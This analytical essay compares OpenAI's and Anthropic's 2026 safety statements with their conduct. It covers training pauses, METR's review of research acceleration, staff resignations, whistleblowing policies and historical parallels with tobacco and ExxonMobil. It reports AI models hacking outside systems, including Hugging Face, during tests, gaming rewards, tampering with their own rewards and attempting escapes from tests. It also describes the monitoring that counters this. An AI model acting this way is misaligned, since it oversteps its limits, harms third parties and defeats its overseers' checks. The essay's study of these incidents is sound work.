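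In Illinois, however, OpenAI passed the second part of the test by endorsing SB 315, which it presented as a step toward a common baseline among the states. One endorsement is weak evidence of a lasting change, especially since Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, had helped found a super PAC that spent $8.2 million against the author of New York's safety law. OpenAI can fairly say that the money wasn't the company's, but Lehane's involvement gave legislators good reason to wonder whether the endorsement or the super PAC better indicated what OpenAI would support next.

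## What companies did when safety was costly

Endorsements and political donations require very little sacrifice from a leading AI company, so they are weaker evidence of how much it will give up for safety than halting a training run, holding back a product or turning down a customer. OpenAI and Anthropic both made some of these harder choices in 2026. The strength of this evidence depends on how much the company gave up, and on whether it acted before anything went wrong or only after outsiders knew about the problem.

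### OpenAI's two-week pause

In the summer of 2026, both companies disclosed that their models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI had long promised to halt work on a model with Critical abilities, but the first time it stopped work was in response to this unauthorized access.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for succeeding. The company also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. On August 18 it said that a significant number of other workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. Other research and work on customer products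 continued.

After its models hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". As a second reason, it cited its August 7 finding that Astra, which had no part in the hack, might be a Critical model. But two weeks later, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that "everything was paused after Hugging Face". The incident clearly caused the pause, even if OpenAI would have added some of the safeguards anyway.

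OpenAI could probably have prevented the hack with the safeguards it was already using for its public products. It tested them and concluded that they would have worked. Before July, it had concentrated its internal monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every training run in which models used tools.

OpenAI now monitors much more. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to stop the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing used for the inference it covers, which means running a model rather than updating it. If a training run used 1,000 chips, 600 of them for inference, monitoring would need another 120, or 12 percent of the total. If the company had no chips to spare, a year of such training would take about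 six weeks longer. Monitoring could therefore delay OpenAI's work more each year than the pause did, though it has attracted much less attention.

The hold on the largest run ended on August 28, ten days after OpenAI announced it. OpenAI later told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra that same day (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). This was probably the run that had been on hold. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating and, in the same post, judged the model's safeguards good enough for release.

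The delay did produce some results. OpenAI built a test based on the July incident. With the usual safeguards off, its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack off-limits systems in 56 percent of test runs, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew about the failure it was testing for, so the result is weaker evidence about failures nobody has seen yet.

### Anthropic's pause

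Anthropic at first appeared to take the opposite position. On August 14 it said in a 186-page report that it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the report's safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Then on August 31 the company revealed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some training for several weeks.

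Since Anthropic was describing changes from the previous month, the pause had probably begun by August 14. Both statements can be true, because Anthropic paused only the riskier training environments and kept developing the models. But anyone reading the company's position in mid-August would have thought it had seen no need to stop any training.

Anthropic also suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. By the end of August it had resumed both kinds of test and most of the training. Some high-risk environments stayed closed pending staff review or better monitoring. The company had added software that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test and alerts a human, and had asked outside testers to follow stricter rules. In August it also found a fourth incident that its original search had missed.

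The company had taken costlier steps before any of this became public:

- In February, it threw away three days of training on its Mythos Preview model because the model was learning to earn rewards without doing the tasks properly.
- In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, because flawed ones were arriving faster than staff could check them. It flagged more than 10 percent of the environments it was using and reinstated them only after repairs.
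- The same month, it began moving roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Most teams had returned to their usual work by early summer.

These steps are better evidence of restraint than the August pause, because no scandal forced them. But they also made commercial sense, since a model that cheats on its tasks is a worse product and a stolen model helps competitors. The effort also neglected the outside tests in which the incidents later occurred, and Anthropic admits that its reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed environments as false alarms.

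Anthropic tested whether repairing its training environments mattered by training a model on 80 environments known to reward cheating. In simulations, that model attacked outside systems and tampered with its own rewards, while several of Anthropic's public models did nothing as severe. This supports the company's belief that the repairs made its models safer, though the experiment exaggerated the problem by training one model on so many bad environments.

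### The automated research threshold

A harder test came in the autumn, over the threshold for automating AI research in Anthropic's safety framework. Anthropic worries about such automation because faster research could bring every other danger sooner. The relevant part of the threshold was a doubling in the pace of AI progress.

Anthropic measures that doubling against a demanding baseline. The pace must be twice what the company would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest pace it sustained over at least three generations of models before it had such help. But an expected doubling is enough, even if the company hasn't observed one.

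METR spent eleven weeks investigating how fast Anthropic was improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there and took no payment. It concluded in November that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have been surprising.

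The main published measurement was a combined score on many benchmarks. The score had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8), and other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration.

These figures leave plenty of doubt about whether the pace had doubled, and outsiders can't resolve it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. That is a sensible precaution if faster AI research is dangerous, but a company that cared only about its trade secrets would redact the same information.

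METR also criticized the public version of Anthropic's August risk report, which said that AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. The public statement was therefore accurate, but it didn't tell readers how close the company was to its own threshold.

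METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the models had not. In May, METR (2026) had already judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a staff survey it cited was weak evidence.

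The company's public position then changed quickly. Most of the wording below comes from Zinner's comparison of the documents.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August | Public risk report | Acceleration is below a factor of two |
| October 26 | Share prospectus | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward |
| November 2 | First amendment to the prospectus | This has already happened once, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
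| November 9 | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model hasn't met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| November 10 | Second amendment to the prospectus | It has met the threshold, because of the progress it expects |

METR published its findings on November 5. The next day, Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. She works at METR but was giving her own opinion and had not seen the redacted evidence. Anthropic's announcement four days later may have been prompted by outside scrutiny or by its own forecasts. The company based its decision on future models but did not say which ones or how much acceleration it expected from them, so outsiders cannot check its reasoning.

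Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to slow down. It mainly plans to respond with closer monitoring, security research, alignment tests and outside review, and its promises to delay depend on its competitors. On November 10 it was still "evaluating the implications". Nine days later Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that Anthropic had activated part of its safety policy. The Future of Life Institute condemned the company for continuing to race toward AI that can improve itself.

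Cotra's analysis also suggests how much a company could lose in a real halt. AI progress comes from more computing power and better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so in a simple model they must work faster by the square of that figure, or roughly four to nine times. Cotra adds that ideas get harder to find as progress speeds up, so the speed-up they need now may be about tenfold. This is a rough estimate, but Anthropic's staff informally report a similar speed-up from the company's internal models. A company that gave up even part of that help while its rivals kept theirs could fall behind very quickly.

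Anthropic accepted a smaller but real disadvantage when it let METR investigate. The investigation led to a public finding, shortly before the company's share sale, that one of its safety reports had been less informative than it should have been. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation, although he wished it had redacted less.

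### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic lost a customer in its dispute with the Pentagon. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government would not accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) describes the company's attempt to overturn a September ruling in which a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one.

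The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that a California court had ruled in August that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

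Anthropic accepted military work but refused two specific uses, and it allowed others that many people would find just as troubling. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Next Web reported that Claude was running in Palantir's Maven system when the US military used the system to strike targets in Iran in 2026. Amodei said afterward that a human makes the final decision.

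No scandal appears to have forced Anthropic to take this position, and the company held to it after the government had made the consequences clear. The dispute is therefore strong evidence that Anthropic will sometimes lose business over a principle. It is weaker evidence about how the company views catastrophic risk, because a company could oppose mass surveillance without fearing human extinction. It is also little evidence about the other three contractors, since a rival could have avoided a public fight by obtaining similar limits quietly or by never asking for any.

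### Restricted releases

Both companies have also limited who can use their most capable models. OpenAI first offered Astra to the US government and to companies in its trusted access program for cybersecurity, but declined to name those companies. A spokesperson said the release was already a few weeks late. OpenAI warned that its safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work by people defending their own systems.

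Anthropic made a similar choice in June, when it released a safer version of Mythos, its model with the strongest hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, calling the company "deliberately more conservative" about that release. Only selected partners can use Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards.

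Restrictions like these lose companies some sales but give defenders time to fix weaknesses before attackers can use the same model. They do little about the danger that Anthropic's automated research threshold addresses, because a company can withhold a model from the public and still use it to build the next one just as quickly. METR's estimate of the pace of progress included models that only Anthropic's staff could use.

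### The costs compared with the companies

Experts who spoke to *Fortune* estimated that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the July hack cost $4 million to $15 million. This is the only published estimate of what the hack cost the company. OpenAI was reportedly hoping for a valuation above $1 trillion, and $15 million is 0.0015 percent of that. The estimate leaves out the pause, the engineering work and the later monitoring, so the full cost was higher. OpenAI called the cost "great" but gave no figure.

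Assuming each of the 150 engineers Anthropic reassigned costs the company $1 million a year, three months of their time would cost about $38 million. That is roughly 1 percent of the $3.9 billion in positive cash flow that Mowshowitz reports for the first half of 2026, though the features they would have built might have been worth more. The Pentagon contract's maximum value of $200 million is about 0.15 percent of Anthropic's cash on hand in October, but the supply-chain designation could also lose it business with other defense contractors.

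Lost time may be a better measure than money of what these companies gave up, because they can raise enormous sums but can't buy back a lost lead. Two weeks is about 4 percent of a year, and OpenAI stopped only one kind of training during that time. A delay this short could still matter in a close race, but there is no sign that either company lost its place.

### Restraint, damage control or convenient delay

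Much of the evidence is consistent with damage control. Both training pauses followed incidents that were public or soon would be, and most of the work resumed within weeks. Both companies were preparing to sell shares. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, observes that the companies seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety without slowing so much that they lost customers.

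OpenAI also had to consider its staff. Several people who had led its safety work had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. He still considered the pause a legitimate effort. If he is right about the departures, OpenAI had a business reason to pause, but only because its researchers cared about the danger.

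Damage control doesn't explain every safety decision. Anthropic's spring freeze came months before the July disclosures, and OpenAI delayed Astra because of its own tests, although that model had not attacked anyone. Investors also don't always reward a company for sounding worried. Some Anthropic investors wanted Amodei to talk less about catastrophe, according to a report by The Information cited in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*.

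Commercial motives are harder to rule out. Both companies needed better security because a model that attacks third parties during a test is a legal and commercial liability, so even an executive who thought extinction was impossible might have approved much of the work. The training pauses gave the companies time to install that security. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that Anthropic said it had paused some environments for this purpose.

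Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thought the company's pause could be a model for the future. She thought companies should take as long as they need to meet reasonable safety standards. By this test, it doesn't matter that the pauses were short if the safeguards were ready. But the companies set the standards and decided when they had met them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of one-off decisions.

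The pauses were real precautions, and with the new monitoring they probably narrowed both companies' total gaps a little, but they did not show that either company would accept falling behind. The closest test of that was Anthropic's automated research threshold. In September, Amodei had named AI's growing role in building its successors as his first concern and called on the industry to slow down. When Anthropic concluded two months later that it had met the threshold, it carried on, promising closer monitoring and more reports.

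OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote on September 6 that racing toward self-improving AI was risky and that he favored voluntary steps to slow down as well as binding rules. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had restarted its largest training run.

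## Testimony from employees and how companies treat it

Outsiders know about the training pauses of 2026 mainly because the companies announced them. Employees can see much more, including what executives say in private and whether teams follow the safety framework when they are busy. But the public hears only from employees who choose to speak, and that choice depends partly on how companies treat those who do.

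### Earlier warnings

Most of the early testimony came from OpenAI. When Jan Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". By that August, around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left within a few months, according to Fortune (2024). Leike went to Anthropic, which was building the same kind of models, so he apparently objected to how OpenAI worked rather than to building such models. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former employee, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI. OpenAI didn't respond to that article.

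OpenAI's exit agreements also discouraged testimony. They barred departing staff from criticizing the company, and people who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. After the press revealed this in May 2024, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that the clause allowing it should never have existed. The next month, current and former employees of frontier companies published an open letter asking for a "right to warn". They wanted companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements over risk-related concerns and to let staff raise those concerns anonymously with boards, regulators and outside experts. Anthropic renounced non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements that July.

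Public resignations over safety were rarer at Anthropic. Mrinank Sharma left its safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*).

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

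He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Anthropic's staff, in his account, understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. This is the participation argument, which he no longer accepted. His charge against Anthropic amounts to a large total gap, since its staff believe the risks are serious and keep building. If he is right about OpenAI, many of the people building its models don't share the fears that Altman has voiced, so taking few precautions would be consistent with their own beliefs.

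Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure to compete, though Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he didn't call it fake. Coxon also thought private companies shouldn't decide alone whether to build such systems, and suggested that the solution might include "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

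He also wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. If so, they are more worried than their public remarks suggest, and comparing those remarks with their companies' safety practices understates the gap. But he named nobody, so outsiders can't check this.

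His time at Anthropic was brief. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, puts it at four months but also gives a July start date, which would make it ten weeks at most. Critics say six weeks. His account of OpenAI draws on much longer experience, though at both companies he worked on models' capabilities rather than their safety.

### The colleagues who agreed

Three Anthropic safety researchers publicly backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, said Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Hubinger believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to find one.

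Hubinger was talking about future models. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that he considers the current risk low. He worries about superintelligence that emerges from recursive self-improvement, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%*. He can therefore help build current models without contradicting himself, even though he expects later ones to be extremely dangerous. But the same view makes the missing plan more urgent, because Anthropic would need it before those later models exist.

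Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan for controlling superhuman AI is probably the most useful evidence from the episode. The *AI Safety Index* had found no explicit strategy at the company, but its reviewers couldn't rule out an unpublished one. Hubinger would very likely have known of one. He also made the admission while Anthropic was getting ready to go public and had strong reason to look well prepared. His admission doesn't settle whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind has a plan.

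Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing AI systems, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". According to Nolan, Marks also said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. In his view, researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

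If Marks is right about senior staff, the people with the most power to add precautions are also the most worried. They may be more worried because they see more, including unreleased models and internal test results, or because they joined years ago, when the field mainly attracted people who already feared AI. His remark is one person's impression, and he gave no figures.

The third researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". The three confirmations lend the account some support, but all came from people at the same company who were responding to the same post.

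Support also came from Paul Christiano, who had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and people to make it safe. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of losing control "in the very near term". He announced that he was joining the safety team of OpenAI's nonprofit within days of another frightened researcher leaving the industry. A person's choice of employer is therefore poor evidence of how worried they are.

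### How Anthropic responded

In its official statement, Anthropic stressed that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to paddo. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that shortly before Coxon resigned, the company had also said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". OpenAI declined to comment to several outlets.

Amodei went much further than his company's statement. On September 12 he published an essay calling on the industry to slow down (covered in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*). The next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". But they disagreed about the remedy, since Amodei wrote that slowing down "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

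According to paddo, Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing", which is a little harsh because the essay also invited outside evaluators to watch Anthropic's pace. A chief executive who publicly agrees with a critic also makes it easier for other employees to speak up. But Anthropic would still set its own pace, which was one of Coxon's objections.

Coxon's first post had 169 million views within five days, compared with about 6 million for Leike's resignation post. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing, because the public had turned against AI data centers earlier that year. He also warns that repetition alone can make a claim seem more plausible. View counts are therefore no reason to believe Coxon more than Leike or Sharma.

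### Whistleblowing policies

Most employees with a concern will neither resign nor post about it, so they need a safe way to report it. The Future of Life Institute scored the companies' whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on 29 items, most taken from international standards. The table shows the averages.

| Company | Overall | Reporting channels | Protection from retaliation | Investigations | Checks that the system works | AI-specific rules |
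| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 5.7 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Google | 5.6 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 9 |
| OpenAI | 5.4 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Meta | 4.7 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alibaba | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI publish a full policy. The scores for Google, Meta and xAI depend heavily on the companies' answers to the institute's surveys. A zero means the institute found no information, and Z.ai skipped these questions.

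The top three are too close to rank. Google received full marks on all four AI-specific items, so its average there should be 10, not 9, and correcting this would put it slightly ahead of Anthropic.

The policies are weakest on what happens after someone makes a report. No company got any points for measuring how well its system works, having outsiders certify it, or watching for retaliation after an investigation ends. Anthropic was the only company with full marks for letting anonymous staff exchange messages with investigators, but it got no points for replying by a deadline or for having a separate channel for complaints about senior executives. OpenAI got full marks for both of those but none for anonymous exchanges.

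OpenAI and Meta also scored zero for protecting staff who report AI risks to outside safety bodies. This became important for OpenAI three months later.

### When the record contradicts the policy

The institute's reviewers thought OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had treated employees in ways that didn't match their policies. They were most critical of Meta, which has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who wrote a memoir about the company. She faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach.

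OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive, in January 2026 after she opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. An engineer at Google DeepMind claims Google unfairly dismissed him after he protested against its military work for Israel, and Google disputes his account. In 2021 Alibaba fired a woman who had publicly accused her manager of sexual assault. The company said she had spread false information.

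None of these cases concerned catastrophic risk, and two of them are disputed. The institute also cites the case of a Google employee whose whistleblowing claim a judge dismissed. How companies treated these employees is only indirect evidence of how they would treat someone who reported a dangerous model.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI's dismissal of the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni became public in October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), the company first said they had broken its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". They had allegedly shared confidential material with an outside AI safety organization.

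ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three researchers gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face hack. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and according to the letter, he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

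OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. It didn't say what information the researchers had mishandled.

Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a real rule while doing what they thought their jobs required. To judge whether OpenAI treated them fairly, outsiders would need to know what they shared, whether METR was entitled to see it, and whether the company has kept employees who were equally careless in pursuing commercial goals.

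OpenAI had already given a similar reason in 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had both worked on safety, for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner says he had earlier received an official warning for sending the board a memo about weak security, as Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI #8*. Two episodes aren't enough to show that OpenAI uses confidentiality rules to punish criticism, and most companies would dismiss people who leaked their secrets.

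Even a justified dismissal can discourage other employees from speaking openly. The three researchers feared that OpenAI's messages about their case had already made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. An employee who doesn't know which conversation with METR broke the rule may decide to tell outside evaluators as little as possible. OpenAI could reduce that danger by explaining the rule without revealing the information.

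### Who speaks and who stays silent

Resignations are a poor guide to how many employees are worried. Suppose Northmoor, the invented company, has 1,000 employees, and five of them resign in one year with public warnings. The public would see the same five resignations whether 100 employees were alarmed and one in 20 of them quit publicly, or 500 were alarmed and one in 100 did.

The employees who remain are no more representative. Many hold shares that could lose value if their statements alarm customers or regulators, and people who reject the participation argument are more likely to have left already. Coxon quit before any of his Anthropic shares had vested, so he gave up future wealth but had less to lose than a colleague who had worked there for several years. Critics suspect the opposite bias, that employees exaggerate the risks because frightening talk raises the companies' valuations.

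Confidentiality also limits what employees say publicly. An employee can describe colleagues' attitudes fairly safely, but revealing a test result or an internal message could lead to dismissal or a lawsuit, so public testimony tends to be more detailed about beliefs than about practice. Hubinger's admission is unusual because it concerns practice and comes from someone who still works at the company.

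### A survey of staff

An anonymous survey across several companies would show how common these views are. If 60 percent of Northmoor's staff answered and 20 percent of those said they feared a catastrophe, the share among all staff would be between 12 and 52 percent, depending on the views of those who didn't answer. That range is wide, but a petition gives only a minimum. About one in ten Anthropic employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, according to an estimate that Mowshowitz reproduced, and the rest may have disagreed with it, missed it or been afraid to sign.

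A survey could also test particular claims. Asking employees for their seniority in broad bands would show whether Marks is right, and asking the same questions at OpenAI and Anthropic would test the contrast Coxon drew. Employees could say whether their team had ever rushed or skipped a safety test, which is evidence about practice that public documents are unlikely to contain. A repeat survey could show whether dismissals like those in October made people more afraid to report problems.

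It is unclear whether anyone has run such a survey. The Future of Life Institute's standard for good practice includes an anonymous survey in which at least 70 percent of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear, but its grading sheets cite none at any of the nine companies. The AI Impacts survey that Nolan compares with Hubinger's estimate covered machine learning researchers in general, so it can't show what employees of the leading companies think or whether they feel free to say it. In 2022 its typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10 percent when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI.

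## Earlier industries whose words and conduct diverged

Outsiders know what AI executives say in private mainly from employees who choose to speak. Researchers who study older industries have better evidence, because lawsuits and disasters forced companies to hand over internal documents. They can also compare companies' promises with long records of spending, pollution and accidents.

### Tobacco

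In January 1954, American tobacco companies placed an advertisement called "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in hundreds of newspapers. The companies said they believed their products were "not injurious to health" and called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business". They promised to cooperate closely with public health officials and to fund research into smoking through a new committee.

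At least one of the companies had reason to know better. Eleven months earlier, Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, had reviewed the medical evidence for the company. He wrote that it tended to confirm a link between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer.

The companies did set up their committee. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* attributes the strategy behind it to John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm. Hill persuaded the chief executives that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it, because they could amplify the researchers who doubted the link between smoking and disease. An auditor who checked only whether the committee existed and paid for studies would have concluded the companies had kept that promise.

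Tobacco companies later used voluntary agreements in a similar way. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* cites a 1989 planning document written for a major British company as evidence that the industry knew its voluntary marketing codes were ineffective. The companies promoted the codes anyway to prevent binding rules and gain credibility with governments. They also ran programs that were supposed to discourage young people from smoking, but these had no effect or made the problem worse.

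A document like this can establish intent, which a broken promise alone can't. But the public waited nearly 64 years after the "Frank Statement" for the companies to publish corrections. The US Department of Justice sued the industry in 1999, and in 2006 a federal judge ordered the companies to correct their statements about the health effects and addictiveness of smoking, among other subjects. After years of appeals, the first corrections appeared on television and in major newspapers in November 2017, according to *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults*.

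The 2006 ruling and two 1998 settlements also require the companies to publish internal documents from smoking lawsuits. The archive is still incomplete because companies can withhold papers they consider privileged or confidential. *Tobacco Company Efforts*, a study of how the industry tried to influence one scientific report, adds that documents alone can't prove that the industry's efforts changed the outcome.

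### ExxonMobil's climate projections

Tobacco researchers mostly compared texts, but Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) compared numbers in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by the oil company's scientists for forecasts of global temperature, and found 16 in 12 documents, dating from 1977 to 2003. Company scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of the forecasts and had passed on the other four from outside research.

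The researchers then checked each forecast against the temperatures that followed. They counted a forecast as accurate if it matched the observed warming within the uncertainty of both. Ten of the 16 passed, or 63 percent. When they counted each graph or table once instead of its high, low and central scenarios separately, 10 of 12 passed, or 83 percent. By either count, 75 percent passed a second test, which allowed for wrong guesses about future emissions.

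Vague forecasts pass such a test more easily, so the researchers also calculated a skill score. A perfect forecast scores 100 percent, and one that does no better than assuming no warming scores zero. If the world warmed by 0.6 degrees and a forecast was wrong by 0.15 degrees, the forecast would score 75 percent. The company's own models averaged 72 percent on the first test and 75 percent on the second. The forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 percent on the first test.

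In 1982, Exxon circulated one of the better forecasts, with a skill score of 82 percent, to its managers in a confidential briefing. In 2000, ExxonMobil's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that nobody yet understood the climate well enough "to make reasonable predictions". His successor, Rex Tillerson, was still stressing uncertainty about the main causes of climate change in 2013.

Exxon's forecasts matched those of independent scientists. Both predicted about 0.2 degrees of warming per decade, so Exxon's managers had no scientific reason to be more doubtful than everyone else. This match matters more than the forecasts' striking accuracy, which doesn't show what the managers believed, because nobody in 1982 could know which forecasts would turn out to be right. Five of the 12 documents were published papers, so ExxonMobil didn't hide all of its science, but its executives contradicted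 it when they spoke to a wider audience.

Two of the three researchers have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, but they base their conclusions on documents and calculations that others can check. ExxonMobil replied that its understanding of climate science "has developed along with that of the broader scientific community", according to *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s*. The forecasts support that claim, but it doesn't explain why the company's leaders expressed so much more doubt than their own scientists or outside ones.

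### Hiding a danger and announcing one

The biggest difference between these cases and AI is that tobacco and oil executives denied or played down a danger, while several AI leaders have warned of one. In 1954, an outsider who compared the tobacco companies' stated belief with their practice would have found almost no gap, because the companies said cigarettes were safe and sold them as if they were. Their dishonesty lay in the difference between what they knew and what they said, which outsiders could measure only once they had the internal documents.

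Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both said publicly that AI could cause a catastrophe, so internal documents from AI companies would be more useful for showing how executives weigh that danger against meeting a release date, or what they expected when they made a promise.

Announcing a risk is more honest than denying it, but it gives the public limited protection. A smoker can respond to an honest warning by quitting, whereas no one can opt out of the risk that AI might kill everyone. A warning about AI helps only if it leads the company, its rivals or a government to act.

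Parts of the AI industry could still follow the older pattern. If Jacob Coxon is right that many executives express more fear in private than in the press, their public statements understate the danger they see, as ExxonMobil's did. Anthropic's August risk report is a much milder example, because its public version was accurate but less informative than the private one, and the company let METR read both.

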